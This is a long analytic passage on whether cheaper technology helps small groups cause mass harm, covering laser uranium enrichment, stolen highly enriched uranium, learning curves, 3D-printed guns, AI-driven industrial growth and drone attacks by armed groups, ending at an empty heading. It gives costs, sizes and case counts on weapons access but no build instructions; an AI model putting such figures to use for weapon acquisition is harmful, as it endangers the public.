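James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued against licensing laser enrichment in the journal *Survival* in 2009. He wrote that a small secret laser plant would probably be even harder to detect than a centrifuge plant of similar capacity, and that electricity customers would gain very little, because enrichment typically makes up less than 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear power (quoted in Lewis 2009, *Acton on Prolif Risk, Nuclear Power*). Acton thought centrifuges were too useful and well established to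 give up, but that laser enrichment could still be stopped because nobody had yet commercialised it.

A physicist and an economist, Slakey and Cohen, made a similar case in *Nature* in 2010. The company had said a SILEX plant would take up 75 per cent less space than a centrifuge plant and use substantially less energy. They estimated that if lasers halved the cost of enrichment and the companies passed on all the savings, the average American household would save about 66 cents a month. With generous assumptions about the growth of nuclear power but a realistic market share for SILEX, they got at most 45 cents. (Slakey later gave an upper limit of $1.85 if SILEX took the whole US market.) They concluded that the benefit to the public was too small to justify the risk, and wanted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess that risk before licensing any plant.

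The industry disputed critics' claims about how small the plants could be and how much danger they posed. GE Hitachi, which then controlled the project, commissioned a panel of outside experts, who found that laser enrichment posed no greater proliferation risk than centrifuges. The company also said the technology was well beyond the abilities of countries that might want a bomb. Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy*, a summary of a *Nature* news story, quotes panel member Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Kerr says the critics were relying on marketing from the 1980s that may have oversold how compact the technology was. The proposed plant would occupy half a square kilometre. He also wasn't worried about spies, saying "There's never been an American A. Q. Khan."

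The panel's work is hard to judge because the company kept the report private. Physics Today reported that Acton told a congressional briefing the report was seven pages long, and that three of those pages were biographies of the reviewers.

Kerr's point about size doesn't really address the critics' worry that somebody might build a plant in secret to make a few bombs. The size of a commercial plant is a poor guide to how big a secret one would need to be. The plant that the NRC has now licensed could do up to 6 million SWU a year, and one significant quantity takes about 5,400, less than a thousandth of that. A 2016 study, cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, estimated that a laser plant able to make enough uranium for at least one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Outsiders can't check this estimate against the engineering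 details of SILEX, which are secret. They also can't check a company official's 2010 claim that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures, because the official did not say what the signatures were, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*

People also disagreed about whether refusing a licence would achieve anything. Some of Slakey and Cohen's critics told them that it was too late to contain the technology, and that if the United States didn't develop it, a less friendly country would. Slakey and Cohen replied that more than 20 countries had dabbled in laser enrichment over two decades without much success, and that such technologies don't usually spread to hostile states until someone has proved them on an industrial scale. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation think tank in Washington, thought the most sensitive fact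 had already leaked, namely "that this stuff can work". On both views, proof that a technology works encourages others to pursue it. If that is right, each successful demonstration matters, and the most important ones have come since 2010.

Commercial laser enrichment plants took longer than either side expected. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed one in Wilmington, North Carolina, in September 2012, and later rejected a petition from the American Physical Society for proliferation assessments. Then the price of uranium fell, nobody built the plant, and the licence ended in January 2021. Slakey and Cohen had noted that enrichment efficiency improved exponentially and thought it fair to assume that the best efficiency would double by 2020, but no commercial laser plant existed anywhere that year.

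Global Laser Enrichment completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied for a licence for a different site, at Paducah in Kentucky. The NRC granted it on 30 November 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) says the plant will mainly re-enrich depleted uranium that the US government stores at Paducah, and that it can make reactor fuel of up to 8 per cent uranium-235. The company has not yet made a final decision to invest. Mercer's *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (2026) says the project will cost $1.76 billion and that commercial production is planned for 2030. If Slakey and Cohen are right about when technologies spread, the period to worry about is probably the 2030s and after.

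The dispute is mostly irrelevant to small groups, because Acton, Slakey and Cohen were all writing about countries. Two recent assessments that take the risk of laser enrichment seriously are also about countries. NTI says that a covert programme would still need highly specialised expertise, and that obtaining the lasers would be a significant barrier even for many states. *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the barriers for non-state actors "prohibitive" because terrorist groups could not handle uranium hexafluoride or operate complex laser systems. It gives no evidence for this, and Iran's and South Korea's secret laser work doesn't show what a small group could do. But 20 governments failed to master laser enrichment, so a small group is unlikely to start with it.

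### Stealing or buying the material

A group that stole enough highly enriched uranium would not need to obtain ore, convert it or enrich it. This is the route that worries most specialists in nuclear terrorism, and it depends little on the price of enrichment.

Fuel from a power reactor would be a poor target for theft. Fresh fuel is not enriched enough to explode, and a memo from Energy for Growth Hub notes that used fuel is so radioactive that handling it without special equipment could deliver a fatal dose within minutes. The memo counts 91 attacks on nuclear facilities and related targets between 1970 and 2020, which caused 19 casualties and no release of radioactivity. It is right about power reactors, but its claim that international safeguards "prevent any fuel theft" goes too far, and it doesn't discuss the highly enriched uranium that some research reactors use. In 2010 the panel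 behind von Hippel's report counted tens of civilian locations with such fuel, enough in total for hundreds of bombs. Many countries have since given up their highly enriched uranium.

People have stolen weapons-usable material. The IAEA's database of nuclear trafficking lists more than 4,000 incidents since 1993, but the great majority involve material that is useless for a bomb. Only about 20 known seizures have been of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In 1992 Russian police caught an employee of a nuclear institute near Moscow with about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1994 police seized nearly 3 kilograms in St Petersburg and 2.7 kilograms in Prague. Later cases in Georgia and Moldova involved grams. The largest of these seizures, in St Petersburg, was roughly a tenth of a significant quantity.

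The seizures are reassuring in some ways, because the thieves were mostly amateurs looking for a buyer, the buyer was often an undercover policeman, and the amounts have got smaller. But the owners had usually not noticed that anything was missing until the police found it. Nobody can tell from the seizures how much stolen material the police have missed, though it could easily be none.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, thinks nuclear terrorism is plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it. He argues that making the nuclear material was the hardest part of the Manhattan Project, so a group that stole it would avoid most of the work. He points to groups that have tried to get the bomb, including al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, and to security failures at nuclear sites. In 2007 armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which held a large stock of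 highly enriched uranium, and in 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached the wall of the main US uranium store. In a 2006 article, Bunn built a simple model that multiplies the number of capable groups, how often they try and their chance of success at each step. With inputs he considered plausible, it gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in the next ten years. He stressed that the inputs were very uncertain.

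John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the chance of a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb and getting it to a target is close to zero. In his book *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists 20 tasks the group would have to complete, from finding corrupt insiders it could trust to delivering the finished bomb. A group with an even chance at each task would succeed about once in a million attempts, and a group with a one-in-three chance at each would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. He adds that someone offering to sell stolen uranium is as likely to be a swindler or a police informer as a thief.

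Mueller's number depends almost entirely on the chance he assigns to each task and how finely he divides the job. If the chance were 90 per cent for each task, a group would complete all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. With ten tasks at even odds, the group's chance would be about one in a thousand. A group that had already completed fifteen tasks would also be unusually competent, so its chance at the sixteenth should be much better than even. The one in a million figure shouldn't be taken literally, but Mueller is correct that many things have to go right in a row.

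Bunn's model has similar problems, and twenty years have now passed without an attack. If the chance of an attack had been 29 per cent in each decade, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance of no attack in either. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's figure and Mueller's near-zero figure equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller's by about two to one. That shift is modest, and the security improvements Bunn was campaigning for may partly explain why there has been no attack.

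They disagree less about how a small group would get a bomb, and neither expects it to enrich its own uranium. In Bunn's view, the danger is that a government loses control of its uranium, so the risk depends on how much of it exists and how well it is guarded.

### Who cheaper enrichment would help first

Cheaper enrichment would help a state more than a small group, because a state is more likely to have everything else it needs for a bomb. Kemp describes highly enriched uranium as becoming the route of choice for states newly seeking a bomb, and names Iraq, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea as countries that shifted towards it from plutonium. A medium-sized industrial country already has chemical engineers, land, a legal reason to buy uranium and police who work for it. If enrichment is its last remaining obstacle, a cheaper and smaller plant makes a large difference. A small group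 lacks nearly all of these other things, so making enrichment ten times cheaper would leave it with most of the same problems.

Even among states, easier enrichment has not led to a surge in weapons programmes. Kemp counts about 25 since 1940, or roughly one every three years, but since 1990 the rate has been about one every six, even though centrifuge technology spread widely over that period. He attributes the slowdown to better non-proliferation efforts and to fewer governments wanting the bomb. The number of new nuclear states therefore depends heavily on politics as well as cost, and it could rise again if political conditions worsened.

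Marvel and May argue that to put enrichment within reach of sub-state groups, a new process would have to be smaller in scale and simpler to carry out, as well as easy to hide. Being easy to hide is not enough, since Iraq managed to hide a programme that used one of the oldest enrichment methods. They thought such a process could have a profound effect on how governments regulate nuclear power. They weren't sure whether SILEX would be a step in that direction, and so far it looks smaller in scale but not simpler to carry out.

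Small groups could still benefit indirectly. Each additional country that enriches uranium to weapons grade creates another stock that someone might steal from and another set of experts who know how to enrich it. A. Q. Khan came out of Pakistan's programme, and a generation later people were worrying about whether extremists could get at the country's arsenal. If cheap enrichment ever leads to a terrorist bomb, it will most likely be because a government enriched the uranium and then lost control of it.

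## What has cheaper manufacturing put within reach?

A small group can't make enriched uranium, but most weapons are made of ordinary manufactured goods, and many of those have become much cheaper. Motors, batteries, cameras and chips now cost so little that price hardly limits who can have them. It is less clear how much of a weapon these parts make up, and whether a group could make the rest itself.

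### How production gets cheaper

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright published a study showing that each time the total number of aeroplanes built doubled, the cost of building one more fell by about the same percentage. This pattern is now called Wright's law, and the percentage is called the learning rate. The learning rate for solar panels is about 20 per cent. Their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*.

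Take a small electric motor with the same learning rate, and suppose it costs $100 once the industry has made 1,000 of them. At 2,000 it costs $80, at 4,000 it costs $64, and at 8,000 about $51. In general:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, when the industry has made about a million motors, each one costs about $11. After twenty, at about a billion, it costs just over $1. Progress slows because each doubling requires as many new motors as the industry has already made. The first 20 per cent cut takes another 1,000 motors, and the twentieth takes half a billion.

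A group working in a garage gains little from this by making its own motors. On the same curve, a group that started from scratch would still spend $125 on its 500th motor, about a hundred times the eventual shop price. This overstates the gap somewhat, because a latecomer can copy what the industry has learned. But a group that buys its motors benefits from what manufacturers learned by making a billion of them.

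Government orders add to that experience. Wright's law depends on total output, regardless of who buys it, so if an army orders a million motors from an industry that has already made a million, the price should fall by 20 per cent for hobbyists too. The army has paid for the new production lines and for the engineers' mistakes. This only helps small groups if the makers also sell the goods to the public, which they don't do with fighter jets. But a sudden large order can raise prices at first, until factories catch up.

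Most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, don't follow Wright's law, according to Our World in Data. Even where the pattern holds, extra production may not be the reason costs fall. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, imagines a product that gets 20 per cent cheaper every two years for reasons unrelated to production. If each price cut doubles the amount people buy, the graph looks exactly as Wright's law predicts. Researchers can rarely tell from real data which explanation is right. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule that assumes costs fall steadily over time did nearly as well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), explain that the two rules give similar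 forecasts because total output usually grows at a steady rate, so experience and time rise together.

The Second World War provides the best evidence for separating the effect of production on cost from the effect of cost on production, because governments ordered weapons to win the war rather than because they had become cheap. Clancy reports that in one analysis of American wartime production, experience accounted for 67 per cent of the fall in labour hours per vehicle and 40 per cent of the fall in total unit costs. If the same shares applied to the motor, experience would explain $8 to $13 of the first $20 price cut. So large state orders probably make parts cheaper for everyone, but by perhaps half as much as the simple formula implies.

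### Printed guns

3D-printed guns are the best-documented test of whether people can make weapons cheaply at home, as opposed to buying cheap parts. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, usually in plastic. In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, used one to make a single-shot pistol. *Printing Violence*, a report by the American gun-control group Everytown, calls the pistol "more of a theoretical threat than a practical one". Later designs can fire repeatedly, and most combine printed and metal parts.

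Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, collects reports of arrests, raids and discoveries involving printed guns or parts. In *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, he counted 165 cases between 2013 and March 2024, with a large jump after 2020. About 60 per cent were ordinary crime and 15 per cent had a link to terrorism. By August 2025 his database held 325 cases (*Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*, 2025). Some of that growth may come from journalists paying more attention, since he relies mainly on media reports, but other researchers see the same trend. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts at least 52 incidents involving extremists from 2017 to August 2025, but still places printed weapons on the "periphery" of the illegal arms trade.

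Police seizures fit that description. New York City's police recovered 10 "ghost guns" in 2020 and 293 in 2025, as Kriegstein (2026) reports in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*. They recovered another 199 by 10 August 2026, about 6 per cent of all the guns they had seized so far that year. These figures include guns assembled from parts bought online, so they overstate the number of printed guns, although the police say printed guns are still increasing. In New Zealand, a week of raids in October 2026 led to 39 arrests and the seizure of 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026).

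A British court gave 13 years and eight months in prison to an armourer who built a 3D-printed sub-machine gun (National Crime Agency, *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed for 13 years*). In July 2025 a Scottish court tried 18-year-old Felix Winter for plotting a mass shooting at his Edinburgh school when he was 15. He had intended to print the guns.

In one of the October 2026 raids, on a house in Kaiapoi, police found five 3D printers, one of them running, and more than 300 guns, parts and rounds of ammunition. But only five of the printed guns worked, and there were just 33 rounds, according to New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms, parts* (2026). The police think some of the other guns would have worked eventually, and the makers may already have sold their best ones. Even so, the house was a long way from the strong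 version of the worry, which the freelance writer Kurt Cobb states in Resilience's *The miniaturization of death* (2023): "Now, an individual with a 3D printer can mass produce weapons."

Myanmar is the main case of rebels using printed guns in a war. After the army seized power in February 2021, many of its opponents began fighting with hardly any weapons, and some printed guns. Dass attributes much of the Asian total in his database to this conflict. There is no reliable count of the people killed with these guns. The rebels are far too numerous to be considered a small group, and they hold territory.

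Elsewhere, death tolls from attacks with printed guns are low. In October 2019 Stephan Balliet, a far-right extremist, tried to storm a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, at least one of which had printed parts. He couldn't get in, and killed two people nearby. Dass calls this the first terrorist attack with a partly printed gun, and says the gun malfunctioned, which reduced casualties. In December 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, with what police described as a partly printed pistol. In July 2026 an attacker at a school in Schongau, Bavaria, badly injured two girls with a knife, as ntv reported in *Polizei sucht Motiv für Amoktat in Schongau* (2026). The attacker also had a pistol, but it failed, according to MOZ's *„Schreckliche Stunden“ in Schongau* (2026). Unnamed sources told the news agency dpa that the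 pistol had possibly come from a 3D printer (*Kreise: Schusswaffe stammte möglicherweise aus 3D-Drucker*).

Most people who make these guns never carry out an attack. Dass found 80 cases involving people aged 24 or under, and somebody fired the gun in only eight of them, mostly by accident or without planning to. Of the 20 far-right cases in his earlier count, Halle was the only one in which the attacker fired. He credits the police, but his method probably overstates their success because the database leaves out guns that nobody discovers. An attack with a printed gun would almost certainly make the news, though, so the small number of attacks is more reliable than the high share of foiled plots.

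### More killing power, or a way round gun laws?

Seven months before the Halle attack, a man with factory-made guns killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The deadliest shooting by a single gunman in American history, in Las Vegas in 2017, also involved factory-made guns and killed 60 people. No attack with a printed gun has killed nearly as many.

Specialists disagree about how good printed guns are. Veilleux-Lepage (2024), in *Printing Terror*, thinks they can rival commercial guns in accuracy, durability and reliability, whereas Dass stresses that quality depends heavily on the maker's skill. The disagreement matters little for mass harm, because even a printed gun as good as a factory gun can kill only about as many people.

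Printing changes who can get a gun. Dass estimates that a black-market gun costs about £5,000 in Europe, while a printed one costs a few hundred pounds at most and doesn't require a criminal contact. For a European without a licence, printing cuts the price by 90 per cent or more. In the United States, however, most adults can already buy a better gun in a shop. At worst, printing could give European countries something like American access to guns. That would be a serious loss for Europe, but no American shooting has killed close to a thousand people.

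Veilleux-Lepage studied 35 far-right incidents and found four main motives for 3D-printing guns: symbolism and ideology, adding to a stock of ordinary guns, getting a gun when buying one legally might alert the police, and making money. Greater firepower wasn't among them. Jihadist groups showed little interest in printed guns for years, partly because they could easily get ordinary ones in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Dass. That may be changing. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that groups affiliated with Islamic State and al-Qaeda are using 3D printing more.

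Small conversion devices are a partial exception, because they add firepower by turning a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one. Dass says they cost less than $5 to make and sell for $50 to $150, and that American teenagers have used them in several fatal shootings. But the devices have to be fitted to an existing gun, and the shootings he describes killed one or two people each.

Printed guns are therefore mostly a way to get around gun laws. They make it easier for someone willing to cause harm to get a weapon and harder for the police to notice, but they hardly change how much harm the weapon can do.

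### Where the home workshop stops

Better printers wouldn't remove the limits on making more destructive weapons, the most basic of which is materials. Consumer printers mainly use plastic. A Texas company printed a metal pistol in 2013, but it used an expensive industrial machine. Metal printers will probably get cheaper, as plastic ones did. But a printer only shapes material, so it can't produce highly enriched uranium, and the earlier stages of a nuclear programme are hard for reasons unrelated to shaping parts.

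Explosives and propellants are another limit. A printed casing is harmless without them, and they come from the chemical industry, where many governments control sales and watch for unusual buyers. People who try to make their own risk killing themselves or alerting their neighbours. Five guns and 33 rounds is about what we would expect if printing had made guns easy to get but left ammunition scarce.

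A secret group also can't test its weapons openly, the way a car company can crash hundreds of cars and publish the results. It can try out a gun in the woods, but it can hardly test a weapon meant to kill a thousand people without giving itself away, so its first full trial may have to be the attack itself.

A small workshop also struggles with quality control because it has few chances to spot recurring faults. Clancy describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson that followed a car plant through its first year after a redesign. Defects fell quickly at first, then more slowly. In one case, two parts sometimes didn't fit together. Workers noticed the pattern, traced it to variation in a moulded part, and fixed it by adjusting the plastic. They could do this only because they saw the same fault repeatedly. Someone who makes five guns will see a few failures and may never learn what they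 have in common.

How much poor quality matters depends on the attack. A gun that jams one time in ten is a terrible choice for a lone attacker who has only one, but an army that launches a thousand cheap weapons can tolerate losing a hundred to faults. Poor quality therefore protects less against weapons that people can make or buy, and use, in large numbers.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Dass says that making a printed gun takes considerable time and skill. He describes a 17-year-old in Singapore who wanted to imitate the Christchurch attack. An American gun maker suggested that he print a gun, but the teenager didn't, citing "cost and technical issues".

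Of all these limits, skill seems the most likely to weaken. Dass reports that newer designs are easier to make and need less assembly. Procedures can also replace some of the knowledge workers gain from experience. When the car plant opened a second shift, the new workers had as few defects on their first full day as the original shift, after a week of training, because the company had built what it had learned into its procedures. A designer can similarly put knowledge into a digital file, and an AI model might help a novice with the rest, but neither can replace a controlled material.

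Armed groups have also tended to be conservative about technology. A Hoover Institution paper on insurgents and new technology draws on its author's work with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s. He says all of them refused cutting-edge equipment that the United States encouraged them to use, because their lives depended on it and they preferred things they already knew. He notes that commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s but didn't reach insurgents until 2014. Judging by this record, cheaper manufacturing will mostly reach small groups through consumer goods that are already ordinary. He finds the record "a bit comforting", but expects armed groups to take up new technology once it is widely available, and thinks advanced manufacturing will make small, smart drones cheap and plentiful.

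### If factories could build factories

All of this assumes that people do most of the manufacturing. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher influential in thinking about the future of AI, expects that to change. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he starts from a familiar limit on growth. A country that keeps building factories without adding workers gets less out of each new factory, because there are too few people to run it. The human population grows by only about 1 per cent a year, so this limit is tight.

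Shulman thinks robots are limited mainly by a lack of smart, efficient controllers, which AI could provide. Robots could then build and run factories that produce more robots, along with the chips and power plants they need. Industry would grow by copying itself, at a rate that depends on how long each copy takes.

He thinks industry could double in less than a year. Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, so physics doesn't rule out fast copying. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he argues that one with good enough software could replace several factory workers. With the improvements he expects from mass production, it could pay for itself in well under a year. If industry doubled every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade, whereas the world economy, which now doubles every 15 years, grows by less than 60 per cent.

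The comparison with duckweed is weaker than it looks, because duckweed makes everything it needs from light, water and a few nutrients, while a robot depends on mines, refineries and chip plants on several continents. Payback time also differs from copying time, since a robot that earns its price in six months has paid for another robot, but somebody still has to build it. As robots became common, the wages they saved would probably fall, and payback would take longer. Shulman's own figures for TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, illustrate the difficulty of expanding quickly. It had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion worth of plant and equipment. He accepts that rapid expansion would raise the price of chips, but thinks customers would pay it if a chip could do highly paid work.

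Wiblin also asked whether construction could speed up a hundredfold or more. Shulman acknowledged that rich countries often restrict building, but replied that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly and that governments will allow more building when the rewards are larger. That is a good reason to think rapid growth could happen somewhere, but it helps much less in judging whether the doubling time would be one year or ten.

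In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse apply Wright's law to humanoid robots. They assume that manufacturers have made 100,000 so far and that the learning rate is the same as for solar panels. If total output then rose 100,000-fold, which is about 17 doublings, the cost would fall by about 97.5 per cent, bringing a $100,000 robot down to about $2,500. In another example, automated factories take two years to copy themselves, and three quarters of them work on making more factories. The number of factories then doubles roughly every two and a half years, or grows about 16-fold in a decade. They think growth could eventually peak at a much faster rate.

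They include drone armies among the dangers, calculating that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They conclude that such drones "could potentially be built quickly and secretively". But fitting in a hangar only makes the drones easy to store, and somebody would first have to make more than eight billion of them. At a hypothetical and very low price of $10 each, they would cost over $80 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Production on that scale would involve many factories and suppliers, so secrecy seems implausible unless a government or a giant company were behind it. Far fewer drones could still do a lot of damage.

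MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. The ultimate goal is something like a 3D printer that can assemble almost any stable arrangement of atoms. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also weapons, including microbes that the immune system can't fight. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. They point out that some version must be possible, because living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery, though cells make only a limited range of things under particular conditions.

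If someone built a machine that could make almost anything, and it became as cheap as a desktop printer, the world would look much more like Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. The machine would take care of precision, quality control and much of the skill. It would still need the right atoms, so uranium would remain an obstacle for longer than most other things. Joy's fear of self-replication would also become relevant, because the machine could presumably make a copy of itself.

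### Cheap goods and cheap factories

These forecasts are mainly about how much industry as a whole could produce, not what a small group could get it to produce. Someone with $500 can buy a phone, but can't have the factory make something else, and the plants that make phone chips cost billions of dollars. Our World in Data lists larger factories among the causes of cheaper solar panels, so what makes goods cheap can also make factories too expensive for all but a few owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse do suggest that a non-state actor might build an automated army from scratch, but their example is a company at the technological frontier.

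Unlike most factories, a 3D printer is small enough for anyone to own, and it makes whatever its owner asks for. If small groups could one day rent a general-purpose robot factory and have it make whatever they wanted, past experience with printed guns would be a poor guide to what they could do. It would matter a great deal who owned the factories and whether the owners checked what customers ordered.

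When this might happen depends a lot on robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", but were improving rapidly. A successful trial on a production line in 2026 is evidence of progress in controlling them. It is weaker evidence about the date of an industrial explosion, which depends on how cheaply manufacturers can make robots, how long the robots run without help, and how much of the work of building more robots they can do. In late 2026 people still do most of the work of mining metals, building factories and repairing machines, and world output is nowhere near doubling every few years. Shulman's process hasn't started on any large scale, though if he is right, it could move quickly once it does.

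A capable robot could help a small group well before then by doing work that would otherwise need another person. A project that needs three people and a dozen robots is much easier to keep secret than one that needs fifteen people. The group would still have to obtain any controlled materials, and the robots' makers might program them to refuse suspicious work. But robots could reduce the need for accomplices, which has been one of the more dependable protections against large plots and which cheap parts alone have done little to weaken.

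## What have armed groups done with cheap drones so far?

Drones give most armed groups their first way to attack from the air, whereas printed guns are a new way to get an old weapon. Armed groups have used cheap drones in combat since about 2016, so there is a record to check, though it is patchy and the counts often measure different things.

### What the drones cost and where they come from

Most groups start with a hobby quadcopter, a camera drone with four rotors that can hover by itself. DJI, the Chinese company with about 70 per cent of the world market, launched its first successful model in 2013 for $629. Its 2025 flagship costs under $2,500, according to *Moving Targets*, an article on drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), an analysis from a South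 African research institute, gives a higher price of just under $4,910 for DJI's Mavic drones. Comparable military drones cost about ten times as much.

First-person-view (FPV) drones come from the sport of drone racing. The pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera and manually controls much of what a quadcopter's software handles automatically. People usually assemble these drones from commercial parts, mostly Chinese, for less than $500. An attacker normally crashes an FPV drone into its target, so it can be used only once, while a quadcopter that drops a small bomb can return and be reused. A $2,500 quadcopter that lasts for five attacks costs the same per attack as a $500 FPV drone.

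Long-range one-way attack drones are small propeller aircraft that fly to a distant target and explode. The best known, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, costs perhaps $35,000, as much as 70 FPV drones, and can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. Shops don't sell these drones, but Ukrainian workshops build similar aircraft, and *Moving Targets* suggests that a well-supported terrorist organisation could do the same. So far, the armed groups best known for using them have had help from Iran.

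### Islamic State, 2016 to 2018

In 2016 Islamic State, which had been using commercial drones to watch its enemies, began using them to attack. The Hoover Institution paper on insurgents and technology describes a special unit that kept detailed records of its operations to improve them. In October 2016 one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul that winter its quadcopters regularly dropped small bombs on Iraqi troops. These attacks caused alarm and delayed operations, but according to *Moving Targets* they did little serious damage and American jamming largely countered them. Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 and most of its remaining territory soon afterwards, and its drone campaign shrank too.

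*Analyzing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Drone) Attacks* (Tilley, Shapovalov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful count for this period. It searched the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2020 and found 253 incidents involving drones. It excluded 80 because a government was responsible or the entry had too little detail about the drone. The remaining 173 attacks killed 92 people and injured 215. Islamic State in Iraq carried out 106 of the attacks.

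The database relies on published reports, and reporters in Mosul can't have logged every small bomb that fell on a trench, so the true number of attacks was probably much higher. Attacks that kill people are more likely to be reported, so the missing ones were probably less deadly, and the database is likely to overstate how many people a typical attack killed.

### The Houthis, Hamas and Hezbollah

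The Houthis rule Yemen's capital and much of the country's population, and Iran has supplied them with drone hardware. They have used long-range drones against airports and oil facilities in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An attack on Abu Dhabi in January 2022 killed three people. Deaths from Houthi drones are hard to count separately, because the group often fires missiles in the same attacks.

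The most damaging strike the Houthis have claimed was on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in September 2019. The drones and missiles killed nobody but briefly halted about half of the country's oil production. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran itself, so this may not have been a non-state attack. The Houthis were still hitting Saudi and Emirati targets in 2026, according to *Armed drones pose growing threat to civilians worldwide* (Alsaidi, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency.

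Hamas used drones in the deadliest attack in this record, on 7 October 2023, when it and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel. At the start, small drones damaged some of the army's observation posts along the border, which made it harder for commanders to see the attack. Thousands of attackers, mostly with guns, then did nearly all of the killing. The attack clearly counts as mass harm, but Hamas governed Gaza and had years of Iranian money, weapons and training. Its drones probably made the attack worse, though it is hard to know by how much, because the army was slow to respond for other reasons too.

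Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia that Iran arms, has caught the Israeli army off guard with cheap attack drones, as the American magazine Reason reports. One of its larger drones killed four soldiers at a training base in October 2024.

### Mexico and Colombia

Mexican cartels have no government supplier and mostly use small commercial drones. Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, counted 221 attacks by cartels and other criminal groups over those five years. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the report, only 27 of the attacks were deadly, and they killed 77 people in total. The data come from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which compiles conflict events largely from media and local reports. The specific group responsible is unknown for 136 of the 221 attacks.

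These counts depend a lot on the counting rules. Håvard Haugstvedt documented only 44 cartel drone incidents between 2017 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). Of the 20 incidents that Doctor and colleagues attribute to one cartel in 2024, 15 happened within 72 hours. Counting those 15 as one attack would lower the number of attacks and raise the deaths per attack. Haugstvedt also found that cartels attack civilians and private property far more often than Islamic State or the Houthis do. He thinks they do this to show whole towns who is in charge. A cartel that wants to control a farming district can do that without killing many people.

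Drone attacks have grown fastest in Colombia, but the counts conflict. ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The ministry's 333 includes only "effective" attacks that struck their target. Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'* gives the ministry's full count for 2025 as 8,395, so about 96 per cent of the attempts failed. Arab News' *Drone attack kills 3 Colombian soldiers* cites a different ministry figure for 2024, 115 attacks on troops.

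The United Nations recorded 121 drone attacks in Colombia from January to May 2026, which killed 21 people and injured 145, according to Libreta de Apuntes' *En 2026, van 145 heridos y 21 fallecidos por ataques con drones* (2026). By November the year's total had reached 358, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026). In September, National Liberation Army rebels attacked a single garrison with explosive drones and killed three soldiers; a military source told AFP that the rebels used at least 20 drones. El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) puts the recent rate at one attack every 20 hours.

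One disputed case can noticeably change totals this small. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, lists at least 12 deaths from a drone attack on a police helicopter near Medellín in August 2025. Briefly's *Colombia on alert as dissident groups ramp up drone attacks* describes what appears to be the same incident but says the helicopter landed on a mine. Those 12 deaths equal more than half the UN's total for five months of 2026.

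### The Sahel and Nigeria

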